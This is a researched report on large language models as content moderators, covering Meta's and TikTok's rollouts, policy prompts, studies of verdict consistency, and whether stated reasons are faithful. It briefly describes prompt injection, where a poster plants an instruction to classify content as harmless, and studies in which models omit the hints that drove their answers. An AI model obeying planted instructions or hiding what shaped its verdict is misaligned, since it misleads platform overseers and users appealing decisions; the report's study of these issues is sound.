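# Language models as content moderators: verdicts, explanations, audit trails and accountability

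## How language models came to decide what stays online

Content moderation means checking posts on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on those that break them. The platform may delete a post, show it to fewer people, stop it from earning money or suspend the account behind it. For about a decade, large platforms have split this work between software and people. They are now giving a growing share of it to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can compare a post with a rule and return a decision, along with a reason in ordinary prose if the platform asks for one.

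Large platforms carry too much content for people alone to moderate. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in three months. Meta, which owns both platforms, removed less than 1% of them and estimated that it removed less than 0.1% wrongly. Wrongly removing 0.1% would mean a hundred million mistakes for every hundred billion pieces. A few years earlier, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions from outside, calculated that 99% accuracy would still mean a million mistakes a day, based on Meta's figure of about 100 million enforcement attempts a day.

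### Classifiers and reviewers

Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, dates the use of machine-learning classifiers in moderation to around 2016. A classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort items into categories. To build one for hate speech, a platform writes its rule, people label thousands of posts as breaking the rule or not, and engineers train the classifier on those labels. The classifier then gives each new post a score, which is roughly its confidence that the post belongs with the violating examples.

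The platform then chooses score thresholds. Typically, it removes posts with very high scores automatically, queues those in the middle for human review, and leaves the rest up unless a user reports them. It also uses simpler tools, such as blocklists of forbidden terms and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Many of the reviewers work for contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) notes that Meta has long paid moderators from firms such as Accenture.

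The threshold for automated removal affects how many mistakes a moderation system makes. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in ten removals might be mistakes. It then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched some off for repair and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that these changes had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the share of violating content that users saw had stayed about the same for most types of violation.

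The other weakness of this arrangement is that the classifier learns only from labelled posts, not from the written rule, and no choice of threshold fixes that. If the platform changes the rule, people have to label posts again and engineers have to retrain the classifier. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), describes this as slow and costly, and adds that older classifiers often miss sarcasm, cultural context and dog whistles (coded phrases that only insiders recognise). The labels are also unreliable. In one dataset the survey covers, made up mostly of statements whose toxicity is implied, annotators agreed only moderately about what was harmful. "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" can be neutral or abusive depending only on tone of voice, which a transcript doesn't record.

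### When the rule goes into the model

A platform can give a language model the rule itself, as text, each time the model decides on an item. This text is the *policy prompt*. In principle, the platform can change a rule just by editing the prompt, and the change applies from the next item onward. The model's output on one item under one policy, such as remove, keep or send to a person, is its *verdict*.

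Meta reported in 2025 that it had trained language models on its Community Standards, the public rulebook for its platforms. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the training material also included earlier decisions by human reviewers in appeals. A verdict from such a model may therefore draw on past reviewers' habits and on what the model learned from general text before this training, as well as on the wording of the rule, which is all a user sees when looking it up.

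In an invented example, a youth worker posts a photograph of blue tablets with the caption "Twenty quid a strip outside the station. Two kids in hospital. Leave them alone." The platform forbids offers to sell illegal drugs. The model returns the verdict "remove", and the platform deletes the post. The deletion is the *enforcement action*. It is a separate step from the verdict, because the platform could instead have hidden the post from recommendations or suspended the account.

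The model also writes that the caption gives a price and a place of sale, which amounts to an offer. This is the *justification*, the reason why the verdict is supposed to be right under the rule. Suppose three experienced reviewers later look at the post and agree that it is a warning. Their answer, "keep", becomes the *ground truth*, the answer that the platform treats as correct when it scores verdicts. The model's verdict was therefore wrong, even though its justification sounded plausible and both facts in it were true.

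The *audit trail* is the stored sequence of records that lets someone later reconstruct and question the decision. It includes the caption and photograph as the model received them, the version of the rule then in force, the model's name and version, the verdict, the justification, the deletion, the notice to the youth worker and any appeal. A complete trail can still document a bad decision. If the platform had stored only the caption's first sentence, an auditor would probably agree with the model's verdict.

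### The jobs a model can hold

A language model can enter moderation at several points, and its power over a post varies a good deal between them.

The least visible job given to language models is screening posts for human review. By May 2025 Meta was using them to take posts out of the review queue when the models classified the posts, with high confidence, as breaking no rule. This frees reviewers to check posts that are more likely to break the rules. A mistake leaves a harmful post online, and the author has nothing to appeal because the platform has taken no action. Finding such errors requires checking the posts that the models cleared.

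At the other end, the model makes the first decision, and the platform acts on it before any person has looked. Running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so in the system Kath and colleagues describe, small, fast classifiers handle most traffic and the language model handles grey areas, such as sarcasm or complex harassment. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a similar mixed system for its own services. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, hash-matching and blocklists together with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a *chain of thought*) before they answer. Staff "may" review what these tools flag.

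A model can also assess a post a second time, after a classifier or a person has assessed it. Meta announced this use for some content in January 2025. This is a cautious way to introduce a new tool, because the post can go to a reviewer if the two assessments differ.

Language models can also explain moderation decisions. Kath and colleagues describe models that draft these explanations with reference to the policy, and Meta's AI support assistant is meant to help users see why a post was removed, how they can appeal and what happens next. Meta presents this assistant and its enforcement systems as separate tools. If one system produces the verdict and another explains it, the explanation can only be as good as the record the first passes to the second. The youth worker might receive a clear and courteous account of the drug-sales rule from a system that did not apply it.

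In appeals, a model can sort incoming cases by urgency or subject and summarize long evidence, such as a video transcript or a comment thread, for the person who decides. That person formally makes the decision, but a summary that reads "user gives price and location of tablets" largely determines it.

Language models also do moderation work that doesn't involve judging individual posts, such as labelling training data for smaller classifiers. In one experiment covered in the survey by Kath and colleagues, three language models voted on examples of media bias and produced 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on those labels performed nearly as well as, or better than, classifiers trained on labels from human experts. The experiment did not test abuse detection, so the result applies there only by analogy. Another study in the survey found that some models labelled too few posts as abusive,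 while others, tuned with human feedback to be cautious, labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets, and a classifier trained on its labels may do the same. Meta has also begun to use AI to estimate how common violating content is on its platforms, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If similar models both enforce the rules and measure the result, violations that both miss would also be missing from the statistics.

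### How far deployment has gone

Meta introduced language models into moderation in stages, starting with second opinions in January 2025 and queue screening that spring. In December 2025, the company wrote that it would move to more advanced models "over the next few years" and reduce human review wherever the models could do the work.

Meta formally announced the change on March 19, 2026. It said it would deploy the new systems once they consistently performed better than its current methods, and would rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). The systems would take over repetitive reviews of graphic material and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. Meta also said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a count of languages, so the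 size of the gain is hard to determine. People would still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the hardest decisions. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people would also keep making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and reporting to the police where the law requires it.

The early successes that Meta chose to publish involve phishing, celebrity impersonation, sexual solicitation, hijacked accounts and a fake shop. In most of these cases, the hard part is spotting the offence, and few people would argue over whether it should come down. Meta's examples do not cover hate speech, satire or political threats, where it is harder to decide what should come down.

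In June 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests that year, according to a Chinese-language summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). (The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the first half of the shift in 2025.) Meta planned to cut human review by more than 90% for some types of content before the year ended. It had been using Google's Gemini for the work and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The insiders expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the motive and pointed to quality, citing tests in which the models made fewer mistakes than people.

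The 50% figure is a share of *human review requests*, the items that would otherwise have gone to a person. It excludes everything that older software settled alone, so it is not the share of all moderation decisions at Meta that language models make. Still, language models have taken over a large part of the work that Meta used to reserve for human judgement, and much faster than "the next few years" had suggested.

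Meta's moderation staff for the EU also fell by nearly a quarter, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to roughly 5,900 in August, according to Drecksler (2026), who draws on the transparency reports that EU law requires of the company. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that by November some employees were describing the change to the Guardian as a mess.

TikTok has gone in the same direction, though the public evidence is mostly about jobs. In August 2025 it announced that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems. In July 2026 it made more cuts to its trust and safety staff, who write and enforce platform rules. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe among the places affected. A month later TikTok closed its Nashville office and laid off 250 employees,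 including moderation staff (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026). *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes the company as pivoting to "AI-first moderation". The layoffs are a poor guide to how many verdicts now come from language models rather than older classifiers, and some may have other causes.

### Accountability

In 2007, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these conditions must be met. The definition fits this setting well. A company that publishes many statistics, but not to anyone who can question it or impose consequences, is transparent but not accountable in this sense.

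In the case of the blue tablets, the obvious actor is the platform, which chose the model, wrote the rule and deleted the post. The forum could be a reviewer who hears the appeal, an outside body, a regulator or a court. The support assistant can pass on an explanation, but it is not a forum, because the youth worker cannot use it to hold Meta to anything.

Within days of Meta's March announcement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs responded in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. They were uneasy about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms" without human rights at the core of the process, and they asked Meta to publish its test results. The Board has only partial power to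 impose consequences on Meta. By the end of 2025, Meta had committed to implement, or at least explore implementing, 80% of the 326 Board recommendations it had answered.

In October 2026 the Oversight Board opened a study meant to guide the whole industry, and asked the public how companies should test and audit language models used in content moderation and how appeals against their decisions should work. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) mentions that the Board has had early access to Meta's new enforcement system. That access was confidential, so for now the Board can ask Meta questions that users and outside researchers do not know enough to ask.

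## From written rule to verdict

The platform takes several steps before deleting the post about the blue tablets, and the language model carries out only some of them. The others determine what the model reads and what happens to its answer.

### The path of one post

The first step determines whether the language model reads the post at all. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company handles subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out items that might belong to the subject, and a slower reasoning model called Safety Reasoner reviews only those items. The classifiers have high *recall*, meaning that they catch a large share of the relevant items, though they usually raise many false alarms too. A false alarm only uses a little extra computing time, whereas an item the classifiers miss usually gets no further review. Even with this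 filtering, the reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some OpenAI launches.

Next, software assembles the prompt. A template in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) combines a task instruction, the policy and the content with the account's name, bio, country, follower count and recent posts. These account details could decide the case of the tablets. If the bio mentions youth work and the account has posted about overdoses for a month, the post is much more likely to be a warning than an offer. If the platform sends only the photograph and the caption, the model has little evidence beyond the hospital and the words "Leave them alone".

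The platform can also explain terms the model may not know. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 English chatbot requests around slang and events from after July 2024, close to the end of most models' training data. They asked 13 models which requests were unsafe, with and without a short explanation of the new term. The explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about a tenth. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged items that are violations. Irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm.

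The model may receive other instructions besides the platform's policy. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack", in which instructions from the company that built the model take priority over those from the companies that use it. If a platform rents its model, its policy may therefore rank below instructions that the platform can't read.

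Some models then write out a chain of thought before they answer, and others answer at once. The difference matters for posts that repeat forbidden speech to oppose it. Bernard reports a talk by the computer scientist Kristina Gligoric, whose team found that language models, including the latest commercial ones, typically confused such counterspeech with the speech it opposed in at least 15–20% of cases. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced these errors substantially. The youth worker's post has the same structure, since it repeats a dealer's price to warn people off.

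The answer has to come in a form that other software can use, so platforms restrict it to a fixed list of labels or even to a single word. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, show how one word can also yield a score. Their model receives a yes/no question about the content. Before it answers, it assigns a number to each possible next word, and the program reads off only the numbers for "yes" and "no":

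s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If "yes" leads "no" by 1, the score is 0.73. The content then counts as a violation with a threshold of 0.5, which Calvi and colleagues use, but not with a threshold of 0.9. A platform normally sets the threshold by trying different values on labeled posts until it gets the precision or recall it wants. As with the older classifiers, it can add a second, lower threshold for referring posts to a person.

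Sending uncertain cases to people works only if the model's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this on two models, Jev and Laya, which return a choice and a probability without writing any text. They measured the accuracy of verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.8. Jev's confidence was useful for selecting cases for review in several settings, though verdicts given with 80% confidence were not always correct 80% of the time. Laya's confidence was less useful for selecting cases.

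*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) replaces the single score with several model agents that judge the same item. It sorts items by whether the agents reach the same conclusion and whether they give similar justifications. Agents can agree on removal for incompatible reasons, which a simple vote would miss. The method was better at identifying items on which human annotators disagreed than the amount of disagreement among the agents alone. The paper does not test the method with working reviewers.

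### Instructions, examples and training

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) named the practice of putting the written policy straight into the prompt. They compare it with training a classifier on labelled posts. In a large dataset, one annotator's misreading has little effect because the other labels outweigh it, but a badly phrased sentence in a prompt affects every post it applies to.

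Policy-as-prompt still requires labelled posts, but for testing rather than training, and testing requires far fewer. Nobody can tell from reading a prompt whether the model will interpret it as its writers intended, so the platform has to compare the model's verdicts with human labels.

A model's verdicts also depend on how much of the policy it is given. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of Bluesky, a social network, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. They collected 4,000 Bluesky posts, labelled them by hand and gave several models either more or less of Bluesky's policy. Models given only the names and definitions of the forbidden categories flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

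Majumdar and colleagues also tried a method that resembles case law. Instead of the detailed policy, they gave the model earlier moderation decisions as examples, ten for each category plus ten safe posts. The table gives the F1 scores on a random sample of 1,000 posts.

| System | Full written policy | Typical past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

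Bluesky's existing moderation system, which combines software and people, scored 0.22 on the same posts. It did not wrongly flag any posts, but it found only 12% of the violations.

Written instructions are better value than the examples, which cost more and did not raise the best score. With the examples, Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower, and labelling the posts cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6.

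Even the best score leaves many errors. Only 2.7% of the random posts broke a rule. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 found two thirds of these, and 45 of every 100 posts it flagged were harmless. Fewer than thirty posts broke a rule, so one or two of them could account for the gap between 0.60 and 0.59. The posts were labeled by the researchers rather than by professional moderators. Because Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' detailed rules, the researchers used those of Hive, the company whose software assigns many of Bluesky's labels.

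The choice of examples matters a lot. Majumdar and colleagues got their best results with typical cases of each violation and much worse ones with the past decisions most similar to the post under review. Mazzoni and Failla, by contrast, found that Jev generally improved when they added the five most similar precedents. The mix of examples may explain the difference. In the Bluesky experiment, a harmless post appeared next to dozens of similar posts that the platform had acted on and only ten that were safe, which would push any model towards flagging it. Mazzoni and Failla drew their precedents from cases decided either way. According to Bernard, Google also includes clear examples of both outcomes when its AI rater vets social media posts for search results.

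A platform with enough data can instead fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on the platform's own task. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Roblox, a gaming platform, did this with more than 384,000 policy instructions. If all the training examples follow one policy, though, the model can memorise that policy and ignore the text in the prompt.

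Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, designed their training to make the model rely on the written policy. They wrote five versions of a policy on each of seven subjects, from very permissive to very strict, and for some subjects added small variations, such as removing one protected group from the list. The same post then appears in the training data as a violation under one policy and as acceptable under another. A model that has learned only what hate speech usually looks like will get many of these examples wrong.

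The resulting model, CoPE, has nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), runs on a single graphics card and answers with one digit. On the developers' own hate speech test, it reached an F1 of 0.91, against 0.87 for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. On harassment, CoPE scored 0.73 and GPT-4o scored 0.30. But Chakrabarti and colleagues tested only American English and used only policies that different readers apply almost identically. They also left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Applying the drug-sales rule to a warning that quotes a price requires judging intent, so CoPE's scores provide little evidence of how it would handle the youth worker's case.

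A platform can also split a rule into component questions. For the tablets, these might be "Does the post concern illegal drugs?" and "Is the author offering to sell them?", and the platform would remove the post only if both answers were yes. This looks like an obvious improvement, and the answers record which part of the rule decided the case.

*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tests whether splitting the rule improves verdicts on hate speech, using three datasets and ten models, including the commercial models GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. Splitting the rule improved the verdicts in 6 of 30 comparisons, made them worse in 11, and made no clear difference in the other 13. Neither commercial model clearly improved on any dataset.

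Paschalides and colleagues explain that when a rule requires several answers to be yes, each question gives the model another chance to clear the post. This helped one small model that had called nearly every comment hateful, because it now correctly classified much of the abuse as unrelated to group identity. But in one test, the share of hateful texts caught by another model, Decider, fell from 76% to 17%. The extra questions also raised the cost of using Jev by 64% to 139%.

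### gpt-oss-safeguard and newer models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a public counterpart to Safety Reasoner, in October 2025. It comes in sizes of 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone may download and run it. The model takes a policy and a piece of content, which can be a single message or a whole chat. It returns a conclusion and its chain of thought, and the developer decides what to do with them. The policy can be about anything. OpenAI's examples include a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews.

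OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which models received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did this for 46.3% of the texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. OpenAI's general reasoning model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and the company's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was trained from gpt-oss-120b, which scored 32.5%, so the additional training helped considerably.

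A model can score 46.3% and still get most individual verdicts right. With ten policies, 93% accuracy on each and independent errors, a model would get all ten right for only 48% of texts. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so the accuracy per policy is unknown. On two public test sets with a single verdict per text, the larger model scored F1 values of 0.83 and 0.79, within two points of gpt-5-thinking on one and more than three points ahead on the other.

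OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. For a platform with a stable rule and many past decisions to train on, a classifier may be cheaper and more accurate. The prompted model has the advantage when the rule is new or changes often, or when labelled examples are scarce.

Another weakness is that the person who writes a post also writes part of the prompt. They can include an instruction to classify the post as harmless, which is known as prompt injection. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tried to make the model write a phrase that a higher-ranking instruction forbade. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%, and both did worse than the models they were built from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, which is not how it recommends using the models,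 but moderation systems also regularly receive hostile text.

Several newer models are designed to follow written policies with less computation. Shieldstral, from July 2026, has three billion parameters and gives a one-word answer without reasoning. Calvi and colleagues tested whether it could tell related violations apart, for example by asking whether a text about a kidnapping describes deliberate physical harm. Its F1 was 0.91, compared with 0.94 for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which is nearly seven times its size and reasons at length.

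The test used texts written by language models, and Shieldstral did much worse on real posts. When Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34% of posts in a random sample, though only 2.7% of the sample broke a rule. Its F1 score was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a general-purpose Mistral model. Shieldstral was trained on short questions, so a 3,000-word policy may have been an unfair test, but real policies are that long.

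Jev did better in the experiments by Paschalides and colleagues. On HateCheck, a set of short texts written to test hate speech detectors, the average of its F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts was 0.960, close to GPT-6 Sol's 0.976. Jev cost about 3 cents per thousand texts and GPT-6 Sol about $1.18. On real posts from Twitter and Gab, a barely moderated social network, Jev's average fell to 0.738 and GPT-6 Sol's to 0.776.

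### The platform's rule or the model's own

Before a language model is given a platform's policy, it already has a standard for what is hateful or dangerous, which comes partly from its maker's safety training. When the two agree, as they usually do, a correct verdict does not show which one the model followed. To find out, researchers have to create cases where they conflict.

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, first asked models to answer "remove" or "allow" without giving them any policy. These answers show the model's *prior*, its tendency before it has seen a rule. They then supplied a policy that was either more permissive or stricter than the prior and counted how often the verdict changed:

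override success rate = posts in D on which the policy changed the verdict / all posts in D

Here D is the set of posts on which the prior conflicts with the new policy. For a permissive policy, Barreto and colleagues include in D every post the model removed when given no instructions, and for a strict policy, every post it allowed, also without instructions.

In one case, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, moderated 500 posts. Without a policy, it removed 373 of them, or 74.6%. Under the permissive policy, it was supposed to remove only posts that explicitly dehumanise people because of characteristics such as race or religion, and leave up those that were merely crude or offensive. The verdict changed on about 190 of the 373 posts, an override success rate of 50.9%, and the model still removed the other 183.

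This understates how well the model followed the permissive policy. The 373 include posts labelled as hate speech, which that policy also removes, according to the key that Barreto and colleagues use. Their results for each type of post imply that there were about 146 of these and that the model correctly kept 112 of them down. That leaves 227 posts that the permissive policy allows, and the model changed its verdict on 156 of them (69%). The written rule therefore failed to change the verdict on about three in ten of the posts where it should have, rather than on half.

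The same correction makes fine-tuning look better. With a strict hate speech policy, fine-tuning reduced Llama's override success rate from 48.0% to 21.3%, which Barreto and colleagues treat as a setback. But 99 of the 127 posts were harmless, and the strict policy also allows them according to the paper's answer key. Fine-tuning cut wrongful removals among these 99 from 37 to 5, with only two fewer correct removals.

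Their results for medical claims are harder to dismiss. A strict policy required Llama to remove every health claim without clear support from mainstream medicine, but it removed only 17.2% of the false claims it had initially allowed. The model may not have followed the rule, or it may have been unable to identify the claims as false, in which case rewording the policy would not have helped.

Llama-3.1-8B and the other model in the study, Mistral-7B, are small and dated. Alloula and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged requests to chatbots in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe" in the prompt. One new definition made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even a question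 about where to find help. Following the new definitions would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5% on average. Leaving out the original definition made almost no difference to their accuracy, which suggests that they had hardly been using it.

The models understood the definitions well enough. When Alloula and colleagues kept the content of the definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the models changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most of them could also follow an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. The exceptions included the Claude models, which got 15–45% of answers wrong when the requests were dangerous but unrelated to sport. The word "unsafe" seems to make models apply their developers' standards, whatever definition they are given. A platform can test this easily by giving its categories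 neutral names.

Makers train their models especially hard on dangerous requests to chatbots, so the prior may have less effect on verdicts about ordinary posts. Other experiments have nevertheless found a similar effect. *LPG* (2026) took content that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the prompt, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised moderation model, switched in only 36%.

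Specialised training can thus make a model worse at following rules it wasn't trained on. Majumdar and colleagues found this with Llama Guard 4, a safety model that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms. Its F1 on random Bluesky posts was 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The general-purpose model Llama 4 scored 0.44 with the same policy. For images, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested existing safety models on 28 policy variants and found them brittle when the policy changed. Both it and *SingGuard* (2026) address this by training on the same content under different rules, much as Chakrabarti and colleagues did with text.

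That training is no guarantee either. Paschalides and colleagues compared the verdicts of seven models on four datasets, with and without a definition of hate speech. The definition changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts. It clearly improved agreement with the human labels in 8 of the 28 comparisons and clearly reduced it in another 8. CoPE, which was built to follow definitions, lost agreement on three of the four datasets. Some of these losses may come from errors in the labels, since annotators don't always follow the definition they are given. The written rule plainly affects the verdicts, but a platform can't assume that it affects them in the intended direction. It has to check this on posts where its policy departs from common practice.

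### When the same post gets different verdicts

Two models can apply the same rule differently. Paschalides and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol the same definition of hate speech for the posts from Twitter and Gab. Luna found 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Sol found 78%, and 64% of the posts it flagged were hateful. This means Luna flagged about 1,140 of the 1,924 posts and Sol about 720, so hundreds of posts would have been removed under Luna but not Sol.

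Some of these differences follow a pattern. Majumdar and colleagues compared Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated and found that the models usually chose the same label. Where they differed, Gemma tended to call crude posts rude, citing the definition of rudeness, while Qwen often called them safe, citing the exceptions. Two of the researchers judged such disagreements and often couldn't agree on which model had decided better. A platform that picks one of these models therefore also picks how strictly to apply its own rule, perhaps without noticing.

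The wording of the prompt has a similar effect. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 2,115 requests for music playlists and rewrote the policy in several styles with nearly the same meaning. Bullet points and sections worked best and long-winded descriptions worst. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version had almost the same average accuracy, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but produced different verdicts on some of the same requests. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. A team that looks only at accuracy would miss these differences, even though they determine whether some users' requests pass.

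Majumdar and colleagues found more stability, with 95–96% of each model's verdicts staying the same when they varied how much of the policy the prompt contained. But most posts on any platform are harmless, and a model will pass most of those whatever the prompt contains. The changes fall among the few remaining posts, which is how the detailed rules could halve the number of flagged posts while changing few verdicts.

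Text in the prompt that has nothing to do with the rule can also change the verdict. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) assigned four language models different personality types before they classified hate speech. The verdicts varied with the personality, and more visibly with the model. The models were small, and platforms are unlikely to give a moderator a personality type, but many prompts do begin by assigning the model a role.

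Much less is known about how well models follow a policy in different languages. Chakrabarti and colleagues and Paschalides and colleagues tested only English. OpenAI has not published a multilingual test of gpt-oss-safeguard's policy decisions. It did test general knowledge in 14 languages, and the larger model, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 85% of the questions correctly in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. A model that understands Yoruba less well will probably also moderate it less well, but these scores don't measure by how much. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, but that doesn't show how well they follow a policy in each language.

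Model updates are the least studied source of variation. None of these experiments compared a live platform's verdicts on the same posts before and after a change of model. The gap between Luna and Sol suggests how such a change could affect verdicts, although these models differ in more than their release date. Meta's reported switch from Gemini to Muse Spark is one such change, and it does not require any change to the public Community Standards.

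## The model's stated reasons

The platform usually wants a reason as well as a verdict. It can keep the model's chain of thought, if there is one, or ask the model for a rationale after the verdict. The youth worker then receives a message, which may come from a template or a different system. People call all three texts explanations, but each is produced differently, and they can contradict one another.

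A language model generates each word based on all the text before it, so a chain of thought written before the verdict can shape it, but a rationale written afterwards cannot. Majumdar and colleagues collected rationales written afterwards. Once a model had labelled a Bluesky post, they asked it for a short justification and supporting excerpts from the policy. Such a rationale may be accurate, but a model asked to support a verdict will usually write something in its favour, whatever produced the verdict. Some companies that rent out reasoning models show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, so the platform may never have the original.

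A model's final answer can leave out much of what appears in its chain of thought. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI built the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword searches are crude, and results from exam questions may not carry over to moderation notices. Still, a platform that stores only the final answer may be discarding the more informative text.

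### What an appeal needs

In the strict sense, an *explanation* describes how the model reached its verdict, while a *justification* shows why the verdict is right under the rule. Suppose the model removed the post about the blue tablets because it has learned that photographs of loose pills with a price usually come from dealers. Stating this would explain the verdict correctly but justify it poorly, because the rule forbids offers to sell, not everything that resembles one.

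The reviewer of an appeal needs the justification for the verdict, because they have to decide whether the post breaks the rule. That depends on the post, its context and the wording of the rule. A post that breaks the rule stays down even if the model removed it for a bad reason.

The explanation matters when the complaint is about the process, for example that the model treats posts in one dialect more harshly than the same statements in another. It also matters when the platform wants to find other posts affected by the same mistake. A good justification can make these problems harder to detect, because each removal may look reasonable on its own.

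Plausibility, or how convincing a text seems to people, is different from both. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) treats faithfulness and plausibility as separate requirements, and adds that human annotations can't serve as a gold standard for toxicity because people understand it so differently. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated explanations of hate speech verdicts in English, French and Greek. Explanations of wrong verdicts scored lower on content but remained acceptably fluent, so a well-written explanation doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

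### Changing the input

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the verdict. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they change a possible cause and check whether the verdict changes.

In the most common test, they ask a question once without a hint and once with it. If the answer switches to the one in the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should acknowledge it:

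faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

In 2023, before reasoning models were introduced, Turpin and colleagues showed that models often gave answers driven by stereotypes and explained them without mentioning the stereotype, as *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

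Young's experiment extended this to 12 models with openly available weights and produced 10,276 switched answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones, and the kind of hint mattered more. The models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when the prompt presented the answer as stolen from an answer key, 53.9% when it attributed the answer to an expert, and 35.5% when it presented it as the model's own earlier answer.

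That last figure should concern platforms that use a model for second opinions. If the prompt includes the first verdict, the model may copy it with no mention of this in its explanation, and the platform would count one assessment twice. Young used exam questions, so the size of this effect in moderation is unknown. A platform can avoid the problem by leaving the first verdict out of the prompt.

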